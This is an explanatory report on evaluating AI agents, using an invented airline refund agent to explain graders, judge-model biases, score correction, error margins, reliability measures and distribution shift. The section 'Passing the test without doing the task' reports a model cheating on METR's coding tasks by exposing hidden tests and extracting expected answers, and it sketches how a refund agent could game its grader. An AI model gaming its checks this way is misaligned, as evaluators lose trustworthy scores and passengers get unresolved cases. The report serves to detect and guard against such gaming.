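An agent's work often leaves a record that the grader can inspect. In a refund case, a program compares the airline's database after the run with the correct final state, with the right sum paid to the original card, the booking marked as refunded and nothing else altered. The result doesn't depend on how the agent phrased its messages or the order in which it took its steps. Each check takes little computation, but the airline has to build a copy of the database, reset it before every case and work out the correct final state in advance.

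False positives occur when the agent makes an error that the database doesn't record. For example, it may pay the right refund but give the passenger a false reason for the delay, or open a stranger's booking in the process. False negatives occur when the rules allow more than one outcome, such as letting the passenger choose between a refund and a voucher, but the grader accepts only one.

An incomplete task description can cause false negatives too. El Filali and Bedar give the example of a task that does not say where to save a file, although the grader looks for it in one particular place, so the test measures how well the agent guesses. They also argue that a grader should check the agent's actions as well as the final result. The airline could do this by logging every booking the agent opens and failing any run in which it opens one it had no reason to see.

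### Experts with a rubric

A rubric is a written list of criteria for a good output. An expert who grades with a rubric sees the whole case and can judge things that no program checks well, such as whether an explanation would mislead an anxious passenger. Expert grading is the most expensive method. El Filali and Bedar consider it the best form of human evaluation but too slow and costly for continuous use, and say that in practice people mostly use it to check cheaper graders.

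Experts disagree most about outputs near the pass mark. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a test in which paid mathematicians spent two days at Harvard grading proofs written by AI systems. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to repair, the standard journals use to accept a paper with minor revisions. Some proofs were so close to that line that the final scores were slightly uncertain. One person involved called the grading "kind of a painful, thankless task", and tired graders are unlikely to grade consistently.

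Disagreement of this sort makes a score noisy but doesn't necessarily raise or lower it, whereas a rubric that everyone applies too strictly does lower it. Members of the public can replace the experts at lower cost by voting for the better of two answers, but they may prefer long or confident answers to accurate ones.

The airline can measure disagreement by having two employees grade the same cases separately. The percentage of cases on which they agree is misleading, because two people who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. Statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha correct for this, again with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Caban proposes a minimum alpha of 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system goes into use. He surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents, and 26 of them included no such statistic.

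### Judge models and their biases

A judge model reads the case, the output and usually a rubric, then returns a verdict, a mark, or a choice between two outputs. It can assess free text as an expert does, and grade thousands of cases for a small fraction of the cost of an expert. But it can also make elementary mistakes, such as the arithmetic errors found in the audit that Caban cites. The airline would do better to have a program check the sums and keep the judge for the wording of the agent's messages.

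A biased judge responds to something other than quality. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists several known biases of large language models (LLMs) used as judges. Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the order, such as coming first. Self-preference is a tendency to favour the judge's own outputs over those of other models. Judges may also respond to an answer's length or emotional tone.

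Some older findings about these biases no longer hold. Position bias is the best known, and testers usually guard against it by showing each pair of answers in both orders. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that it had almost disappeared from five language models of 2026. These models gave lower marks to answers that the researchers had padded with extra words, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, gave them higher marks. The newer models' reactions to emotional tone and appeals to authority had not weakened. According to the paper, rewriting the answers may have changed more than the intended cue, and only human grades for the same answers could settle this.

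Judge models also differ in their biases. In the *Judging the Judges* (2026) experiments, most judge models preferred the longer of two answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter. Claude and GPT-4o marked down filler but still gave credit for completeness. Self-preference also varied from model to model. The airline therefore can't use the same bias correction for every judge model.

A panel of several judges helps when their errors differ, but judges who share an error can unanimously pass an invalid output. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence that panels of smaller models from different companies can reduce bias, but also that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* reports that, in the rubric-grading cases where a specialised judge called Jev was most confidently wrong, about 96 per cent of the verdicts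 from language models repeated its error.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) also found biases that judges share with each other but not with people. Judges' ratings of how wordy a model's answers were had a correlation of 0.87 with the answers' actual length, compared with 0.44 for human raters, so people evidently meant more by wordiness than the number of words. This difference appeared only because people had rated the same answers. Adding judges or swapping the order of the answers would not have revealed it.

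### Correcting the score for the judge's errors

If the airline knows how often its judge makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) does this with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. A screening test misses some patients and wrongly flags some healthy people, so the share of people who test positive differs from the share who are ill. A judge model's mistakes distort its estimate of the share of valid outputs in the same way.

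The correction needs two numbers. The true positive rate is the share of valid outputs that the judge passes, and the false positive rate is the share of invalid outputs that it passes. The outputs it passes come from both groups, so

observed rate = true rate × true positive rate + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate.

Multiplying out the last term and moving the false positive rate to the left gives

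observed rate − false positive rate = true rate × (true positive rate − false positive rate).

Dividing both sides by the difference in the final bracket leaves the correction:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a judge model grades 400 of the refund agent's cases and passes 360, or 90 per cent. It passes 98 per cent of valid outputs but also 40 per cent of invalid ones, perhaps because a polite and fluent message hides a misapplied rule. The corrected rate is (0.90 − 0.40) / (0.98 − 0.40) = 0.50 / 0.58 = 86.2 per cent. The expected numbers of cases, rounded, are as follows.

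| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid outputs | 338 | 7 | 345 |
| Invalid outputs | 22 | 33 | 55 |
| Total | 360 | 40 | 400 |

At 10,000 cases a month, the airline would expect 1,000 mishandled cases based on the uncorrected score and about 1,380 based on the corrected one. If the pass mark were 88 per cent, the correction would change the result from a pass to a fail.

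The judge agrees with the true verdict in 371 of the 400 cases, or 93 per cent, but it misses two in five of the agent's mistakes, which are what the airline wants to find. Its Krippendorff's alpha would be about 0.65, well below the 0.80 that Caban proposes.

Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge overstates low true rates of valid outputs and understates high ones. The point where it switches from one to the other depends on the judge's false positive and false negative rates. For the airline's judge, that point is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.02), or about 95 per cent. An agent better than that would get an observed score below its true rate, because it would produce so few invalid outputs that false negatives would outnumber false positives.

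The correction also makes the result less precise. If we treat both judge rates as known, the 95 per cent interval, which allows for chance in which cases the airline sampled, runs from about 81.1 to 91.3 per cent. Without the correction, it would run from about 87.1 to 92.9 per cent. Dividing by 0.58 widens the interval, and a worse judge would make the divisor smaller and the interval wider still. If a judge passed valid and invalid outputs equally often, its verdicts would carry no information and the formula would divide by zero.

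### Where the judge's error rates come from

The airline has to estimate the two rates from a calibration sample, a set of outputs that both the judge and qualified people grade. The people should not see the judge's verdicts before grading, since these might sway them. The true positive rate is the share of the outputs people graded valid that the judge passes, and the false positive rate is the share of those they graded invalid that it passes. The method treats the human grades as the truth, so careless grading makes the correction unreliable.

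These estimates are uncertain too. If staff labelled 100 valid and 100 invalid outputs, and the judge passed 98 of the valid ones and 40 of the invalid ones, the interval formula that Lee and colleagues recommend would give a range of about 79 to 94 per cent. They suggest starting with a pilot of perhaps ten outputs of each kind and using the results to decide how many more of each to label. Under their rule, staff would label roughly half as many invalid outputs as valid ones for the refund agent. But invalid outputs are harder to find, because at an error rate of 13.8 per cent staff would have to read more than 700 random cases to find 100.

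For a single decision, the airline would learn more by having staff grade outputs directly than by having them calibrate the judge. If staff graded 200 random cases, the margin of error at the same true rate would be about 4.8 percentage points either way, compared with about 7.6 when the 200 labels are used for calibration. According to Lee and colleagues, using a judge improves on human grading alone only if the judge is accurate enough. Their formula implies that a judge equally accurate on valid and invalid outputs must be right at least 85 per cent of the time. They tested seven judge models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. None was accurate enough, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

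A judge is more attractive if the airline can calibrate it once and reuse it, but this is safe only if its error rates stay the same. Lee and colleagues assume that the judge's verdict depends only on whether an output is valid. If so, the old error rates still apply when the agent improves, because only the mix of valid and invalid outputs has changed. Judges' known biases give reason to doubt this assumption. For example, if a judge is biased toward long answers and a new model writes longer ones, the judge's false positive rate will rise.

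Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the assumption of shared error rates by comparing two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on questions with known answers. On biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind with an interval that clearly excluded the true difference. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma: the difference between its true and false positive rates was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. The correction divides by this difference, so a small difference magnifies any mismatch between the shared rates and a model's own.

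Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful. Fiedler got better results from PPI++, which starts from the human grades for each model and refines them with the judge's verdicts, giving the judge less weight the worse it is. PPI++ identified the right winner in biology but overstated the lead. In mathematics, where the two models performed almost equally well, it was the most reliable method he tried. Raw verdicts and shared error rates both wrongly put Gemma behind.

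PPI++ relies on the difference between human and judge grades, and Lee and colleagues show that such methods give inaccurate estimates when the calibration sample contains a different share of valid outputs from the test. A sample of half valid and half invalid refunds would cause this problem. If the airline uses PPI++, it should therefore take a random sample of the current agent's outputs. With either method, it should have people label new outputs when it changes the agent's model. Fiedler also asks anyone who publishes a judge's scores to report the judge's error rates and whether the scores are corrected.

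### Passing the test without doing the task

Some outputs pass because the system has exploited a weakness in the grader. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat this as one instance of a wider problem in which a score improves under pressure but the property it is meant to measure does not. They caution that the published cases come from particular tasks and harnesses and do not show how common the behaviour is.

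How testers treat cheating can affect a result more than any other choice they make. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, and records how consistently the model completes each one. METR uses these records to calculate the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time.

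METR (2026) defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

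METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave the model an estimated time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating raised the estimate to 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because this left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Counting those attempts as successes raised it to more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Instead, it used the general trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

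Which of these figures to use depends on the claim being tested. An employer who wants to know whether the model will do a job as instructed should count cheating as failure. This may understate the model's capability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Excluding cheating avoids assuming that the model would otherwise have failed, but it removes the tasks where cheating was most frequent. Counting cheating as success measures how good the model is at getting points. METR also suspects that the wording of its tasks and instructions affects how often models cheat, so another tester might find a different rate.

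The estimates of 11.3 and 71 hours also depend on METR having noticed the cheating, because any cheating it missed counts as honest success in both.

The refund agent could also cheat in simpler ways. If the grader checks whether a case is marked as resolved, the agent can mark it without answering the passenger. If the agent can read the folder that holds the expected results, it can copy them. The airline should keep the expected results and the grader's records out of the agent's reach, and someone should read the full logs of a sample of passed cases, especially those the agent finished suspiciously fast. Before testing the real agent, the airline can also run a deliberately useless one that closes every case with a polite apology. Any case this agent passes needs a better grader, unless a polite refusal was the right answer.

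## Repeated runs, margins of error and stated confidence

Even with a perfect grader, a success rate from a few hundred cases only estimates how the refund agent will do on the thousands that follow. A margin of error shows how much the rate could have differed by chance with another sample of cases, and repeated runs show how much the agent's results vary on the same case. To catch likely failures before they reach passengers, the airline also needs a signal such as the agent's stated confidence.

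### The margin around a success rate

The standard error measures how much a success rate would typically vary if testers drew a fresh sample of cases each time. For n independent cases and a success rate p, it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n).

Suppose staff grade 400 of the refund agent's cases and find 360 of them valid, or 90 per cent. (These figures, like all those for the airline in this section, are invented.) The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. A 95 per cent interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, from 87.1 to 92.9 per cent. At 10,000 cases a month, the airline should expect roughly 700 to 1,300 mishandled cases. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, halving the margin would take 1,600 cases instead of 400.

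The formula is valid only if the cases are independent. If the 400 cases came from 40 cancelled flights with ten passengers each, they would not be independent, because an agent that misreads the notice for one flight will probably mishandle several of its passengers. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the variance (the square of the standard error) by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of cases in each group and r is the correlation between results in the same group. With ten passengers to a flight and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 3.7. The standard error rises from 1.5 to 2.9 points, so the 400 cases give the same precision as about 108 independent ones.

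Military testers have the same difficulty with trials held on the same day. Mobility Engineering's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* summarises a paper that recommends a statistical model that gives each group of results, such as one day's trials, its own deviation from the overall average. This lets analysts generalise beyond the few days on which they tested.

The right margin of error also depends on what the test is meant to measure. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which introduces a February 2026 report, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is the success rate on a test's fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy is the rate across the larger population of similar questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, likewise treats test questions as a sample from a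 larger, unseen population. The airline needs generalised accuracy because next month's passengers are not in its test. The interval for generalised accuracy is wider, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalised accuracy.

Running each case several times narrows the interval only in part. If testers run n cases K times each, the variance of the estimated generalised accuracy is

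(variance between cases + variance within cases / K) / n.

Results vary between cases because some cases are harder than others, and within cases because the agent is inconsistent. Extra runs reduce only the variance within cases. Five runs of 400 cases provide no more information than one run if the agent always gives the same result on a given case, and as much as one run of 2,000 cases if every result is pure chance.

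NIST measured how much results varied between runs of the same question and from one question to another. It did this for two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged about 83 per cent. On word problems about small tables, results varied less between runs but more between questions. The pattern was reversed on questions about whether an argument is logically valid, so extra runs would help more there. NIST separated the two kinds of variance with generalised linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each language model's ability together. This method often gives narrower intervals than simple averaging, but it depends on more assumptions about the data.

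### Giving clerks and the agent the same cases

To pass, the agent must do at least as well as the airline's clerks. Suppose the clerks settle the same 400 cases and get 344 (86 per cent) right, while the agent gets 90 per cent right. If the airline treated the results as two unrelated samples, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.0150² + 0.0173²) = 0.0229. The 95 per cent interval for the agent's lead would run from −0.5 to 8.5 percentage points, so the clerks might still be better.

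Both the agent and the clerks tend to get confusing cases wrong. A paired comparison removes the effect of this shared difficulty by comparing their results on each case.

| | Clerks right | Clerks wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent right | 334 | 26 | 360 |
| Agent wrong | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 344 | 56 | 400 |

The airline scores each case 1 if only the agent was right, −1 if only the clerks were right, and 0 otherwise. The average is (26 − 10) / 400 = 0.04, the same four-point lead as before. The variance of these scores is (26 + 10) / 400 − 0.04² = 0.0884, so the standard error of the average is √(0.0884 / 400) = 0.0149. The interval now runs from 1.1 to 6.9 points, which supports the claim that the agent does at least as well as the clerks. Pairing narrows the interval more when the agent and the clerks succeed and fail on the same cases more often.

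A paired comparison needs a result for every case. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, evaluators routinely discard these results once they have calculated the total, so a buyer usually can't make one from published scores.

### When no failure has occurred

The airline also decided that the agent would fail outright if it made a single payment to a stranger's card. Suppose the agent handles 300 cases without making such a payment. The usual formula gives a standard error of √(0 × 1 / 300) = 0, which would wrongly imply that the agent never makes such payments.

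A better approach is to find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When f is small, ln(1 − f) is very close to −f, so f ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three, and it means that after n independent trials with no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

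For 300 clean cases, the bound is 1 per cent, which would still allow 100 payments to strangers a month. The airline would need 30,000 clean cases, or three months of its entire volume, to lower the bound to one such payment a month. If one failure occurred, the bound would rise to about 4.7/n. Random testing alone therefore needs a large number of cases to show that a serious failure is very rare, and blocking payments to strangers in the software may be a better safeguard.

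Ten cases run 30 times each do not count as 300 independent trials for this bound. The bound also covers only cases like those in the sample, and a fraudster will look for cases unlike them.

### Statistical guidance in 2026

Official guidance on these methods is recent and still partly in draft. The draft described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* devotes one of its three parts to analysing and reporting results. NIST released it in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. NAAIMES, an international AI measurement network of nine countries and the European Union, builds on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The NAAIMES document mainly covers automated tests of models, though it says many of its practices also apply to agents.

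NAAIMES advises evaluators to run several trials per item and report standard errors or intervals. Where possible, they should choose the number of items by power analysis, which calculates the sample size needed to detect a given difference. If the agent and the clerks disagreed as often as in the table above, the airline would need about 430 cases for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true four-point lead.

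NAAIMES suggests that evaluators start by using 70 to 80 per cent of their items to tune prompts and settings and keeping 20 to 30 per cent for the final test. With a small set of items, this split could leave a wide margin of error. If the airline kept only 100 of its 400 cases for the final test, the margin around a 90 per cent success rate would double to 5.9 points either way. NAAIMES calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of each set matters more, so the airline could tune on a smaller share and keep more cases for the final test.

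A correctly calculated interval can still be too narrow. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that standard intervals ignore variation from the prompt's wording, the choice of judge model and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Adding test cases makes the problem worse, because the interval shrinks around a figure that another reasonable wording or judge would have shifted, and so becomes more likely to miss the true value. The airline could repeat part of its test with several wordings and a second judge, then report how far the results differ.

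NAAIMES notes that a model's outputs still vary when the temperature is set to zero, for example because of how the provider groups requests for processing.

### Succeeding once or every time

When an agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails on the same task, two statistics describe its results in very different ways. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then for that task

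pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

Testers calculate pass^k, the probability that k runs of a task all succeed, for each task and then average the results over all tasks. Averaging the success rates first would hide any differences between tasks. Testers estimate pass^k as the share of possible groups of k observed runs that contain only successes. If four of five runs succeed, six of the ten possible pairs contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60 per cent.

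Pass@k suits work where someone can recognise a good result and discard the rest, such as writing a program that must pass a reliable set of tests. The refund agent gets one attempt at each claim. If five passengers make the same valid claim, all five should be paid, so pass^5 is the more relevant figure.

Two agents can have the same 80 per cent success rate even if one always fails on the same fifth of tasks and the other has a 20 per cent chance of failing on any task in any run.

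| | Success rate | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on the same tasks | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Fails at random | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |

The agent that fails on the same tasks is easier to deploy if the airline can recognise those tasks in advance. If it always fails on bookings paid partly with vouchers, the airline can send those 2,000 cases a month to staff and leave the other 8,000 to the agent, which settles them correctly. Engineers can also reproduce the fault and try to repair it. If the failing cases have nothing visible in common, the airline loses much of this advantage, though engineers can still reproduce the failures.

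Repeating a task can reduce random failures. The airline could have the second agent draft five decisions on each claim and act on the majority. If every decision were either to pay or to decline, and the runs were independent, the majority would be right 94 per cent of the time, leaving about 580 wrong decisions a month. Acting only when all five drafts agree would leave about three wrong decisions a month, but staff would have to handle some 6,700 disputed cases, more than three times as many as with the predictable agent.

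### Using confidence to choose cases for review

An agent's confidence scores could also help identify the cases that need human review. Rabanser and colleagues describe how Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, although the airline's policy did not allow it. The answer expressed no uncertainty. The customer bought a full-fare ticket, and a tribunal in British Columbia later ordered the airline to pay damages. A low confidence score could have sent the answer to an employee first, but only if the chatbot was less confident when it was wrong.

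Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual success. A well-calibrated agent succeeds in about 80 per cent of the cases where it states 80 per cent confidence. To measure calibration, testers sort cases into bands of similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the success rate in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more cases.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures. Testers compare every success with every failure and calculate the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence, counting ties as half. A result of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

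The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better, and an agent that always states 50 per cent confidence scores 0.25.

Suppose one refund agent succeeds in 80 per cent of cases and states 80 per cent confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination is 0.5 and its Brier score is 0.16. If the airline sends 2,500 of the month's 10,000 cases to staff, the airline can only pick them at random, and the agent will still mishandle about 1,500 of the remaining 7,500.

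A second agent has the same success rate but states 96 per cent confidence in 7,500 cases and 32 per cent in 2,500. If it is right in 96 per cent of the first group and 32 per cent of the second, it is also perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination is 0.88 and its Brier score is 0.083. When the airline sends the 2,500 low-confidence cases to staff, only 300 errors remain in the other 7,500. Staff review as many cases as they did with the first agent, but only a fifth as many errors go unreviewed.

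Discrimination is enough for this kind of routing. If the second agent stated 99 per cent and 90 per cent confidence for the same two groups, it would be badly overconfident, but the airline could still review the lower group. Calibration matters when the airline sets a fixed threshold, because a rule to review everything below 85 per cent would send none of this agent's cases to staff.

### Twelve measures of reliability

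The agent study by Rabanser and colleagues, presented in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, takes its four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divides them into twelve measures. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Measure | What testers calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
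| | Types of action | How similar the mix of actions is between runs |
| | Order of actions | How similar the sequence of actions is between runs |
| | Resources | How little cost, time and number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Success rate with tool faults, divided by the normal rate |
| | Environment | Success rate with altered data formats and tools, divided by the normal rate |
| | Wording | Success rate with paraphrased instructions, divided by the normal rate |
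| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had higher confidence |
| | Brier | 1 minus the Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity in tasks where it broke one |

The study tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an assistant to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. From τ-bench, the study used the airline customer service tasks, in which an agent talks to a simulated passenger and changes bookings or pays refunds.

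An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26. On these, accuracy rose significantly and calibration improved. An agent that is confidently right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. For the wording test, GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. For the fault test, software around the agent's tools triggered a fault, most often a timeout or a server error, with probability 0.2 at each call. The environment test renamed data fields and changed date and time formats. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from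 0 to 100.

With only 26 airline tasks, small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better. For an agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the 95 per cent margin of error for generalised accuracy is about 15 percentage points either way if it always fails on the same tasks, and about 7 if it fails at random. For the 165 GAIA tasks, the margins are about 6 and 3 points.

### How the 15 models performed

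Outcome consistency was low across the models, with a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k. The study calculates outcome consistency as (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed, and averages the scores over tasks. A task scores 1 when every run has the same result and 0 when half succeed. The 15 agents score from 0.55 to 0.87 on the leaderboard of Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's results.

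Using only five runs somewhat overstates the consistency of an inconsistent agent, because a few runs can agree by chance. An agent that succeeded on every task with probability 0.8 would have an outcome consistency of 0.36 over unlimited runs but about 0.49 on average over five. An agent can also score well by failing consistently. The least accurate agent on the leaderboard, which succeeds in 16.7 per cent of tasks, has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

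In an earlier version of the study, the formula scored any task with mixed results as 0. The researchers corrected it after four readers reported the error. They also blocked three ways agents could reach GAIA's answers, including through online copies of the benchmark.

The agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order. Their use of computing resources varied too, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Most runs used temperature zero, so agents run at a higher temperature may be less consistent than these were.

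Rewording the instructions affected some models much more than others. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers think a slight misreading does limited damage on τ-bench because the benchmark allows only a narrow range of actions, whereas on GAIA a misreading can lead to an entirely different web search. Good results on τ-bench may therefore not carry over to an airline's agent that has more freedom.

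Most models scored close to 1 for faults and altered environments, but these tests were fairly mild. In the study's published pseudocode, the software retries a faulty call up to three times before the agent sees an error, and the retries have a 30, 50 and 70 per cent chance of succeeding. This means 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5 per cent, of faults would remain after all three retries. If the experiments followed this code, the agents saw an error in only about 2 per cent of calls. The environment test on τ-bench included a change to US-style dates, like the one that misled the airline's agent, but Rabanser and colleagues say they covered only a small part of the changes agents meet in use. For example, they did not test a restructured database or a new version of an outside service.

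Calibration improved markedly in recent models, particularly Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but stagnated or got worse on GAIA. On the Princeton University leaderboard, calibration ranges from 0.36 to 0.93, but discrimination only from 0.54 to 0.75. Even the agent with the highest discrimination score gave the success higher confidence in only about three out of four pairs of one success and one failure. Before the airline uses stated confidence to decide which refunds skip review, it should check on its own cases how many errors would get through.

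Overall reliability, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, showed moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. This is partly because robustness scores that start near 1 have little room to rise. Rabanser and colleagues accept that reliability would not need to be measured separately from capability if a model were always right, but no model they tested was close to that. The study used only one harness for each benchmark, so other harnesses might give different results.

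The researchers left safety out of the average and made it a separate condition that an agent must meet, because an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent would still have an excellent average. Combined figures can hide failures. On the leaderboard, the agent with the highest safety score, 1.00 after rounding, still broke a rule in about one task in a hundred.

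Recent models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The researchers used GPT-4o to find violations and rate their severity, so these results depend on its accuracy. On τ-bench, the most common violations across all models were wrong charges and refunds. The airline should therefore report these errors separately from any overall reliability score.

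## Performance when conditions differ from the test

The margins of error calculated so far assume that next month's cases come from the same population as the test cases. They do not account for distribution shift, so an agent that did well on 400 cases from a quiet May may do much worse in a stormy December. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* that evidence of robustness to one kind of change does not establish robustness to another. A claim that the refund agent is robust must therefore specify the change, its severity, and how well the agent must still perform.

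### Three kinds of change

The mix of cases can change even when the right answer to each case stays the same. After a week of storms, more passengers file claims that are hard to assess, for journeys with several connections and fares partly paid in vouchers. Statisticians call a change in how often different inputs occur "covariate shift", and a change in how often different right answers occur "prior-probability shift".

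The right answer for a given input can also change, which is known as concept shift. If the airline shortens its deadline for claims from 30 days to 14, a claim made on day 20 goes from valid to late, even though the passenger writes the same message.

Finally, the instruments or tools that supply the input can change, as when the booking database switched its dates from day-month to month-day. Such faults can be easy to miss. The agent can confuse the day and the month only when the day is 12 or lower and differs from the month, which is true of 132 dates in a year, or about 36 per cent. If the airline tested the new format only on flights in the second half of a month, it would probably find nothing wrong.

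### Predicting the effect of a new mix

Suppose the refund agent is right in 90 per cent of simple cases and 52 per cent of complex ones. (The airline's figures in this section are again invented.) Its overall accuracy is an average of the two, weighted by how common each type of case is:

overall accuracy = share of simple cases × 0.90 + share of complex cases × 0.52.

| Simple / complex | Calculation | Overall accuracy | Mishandled cases a month |
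|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.52 | 86.2% | 1,380 |
| 60 / 40 | 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.52 | 74.8% | 2,520 |

The agent has not changed, but its accuracy falls by 11.4 percentage points, and the airline has over a thousand more mishandled cases to correct.

The airline could have predicted this from its original test by reweighting the results. Each test case gets a weight equal to its type's share of cases in the new conditions divided by that type's share in the test. Simple cases get 0.6 / 0.9, or two thirds, and complex cases get 0.4 / 0.1, or 4. The weighted average of the old results is then 74.8 per cent.

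Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because it relies heavily on the few complex cases in the test. If 40 of the 400 test cases were complex, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 3.2 percentage points for the original mix and 6.5 for the new one. With 200 cases of each type, the margin for the new mix would be about 3.7. An airline that expects the mix to change should therefore test a larger share of complex cases than it normally receives, and weight the results to estimate average performance on its usual mix. It should also reweight the clerks' results before comparing them with the agent's, since clerks find complex cases harder too.

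Reweighting works only if the agent's accuracy on each type of case stays the same, and a change in the rules alters that accuracy. Suppose the shorter deadline reverses the right answer in one in five simple cases, and nobody updates the agent's instructions. If every decision is either to pay or to decline, the agent's accuracy on the affected cases falls from 90 to 10 per cent. Its accuracy on all simple cases falls to 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 74 per cent, and its overall accuracy with the original 90/10 mix falls to 71.8 per cent. Reweighting would still predict 86.2 per cent, because the mix is the same. The old cases are still useful, but staff have to work out the right answers again under the new deadline.

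A new date format causes the same problem because it lowers accuracy within each type. Reweighting also fails when the test contains no cases of some type, because no weight can replace missing results. And it can mislead when the types are too broad. If "complex" covers both voucher payments and group bookings, and only group bookings become more common, the old figure of 52 per cent may no longer apply.

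### Holding out periods, sites and people

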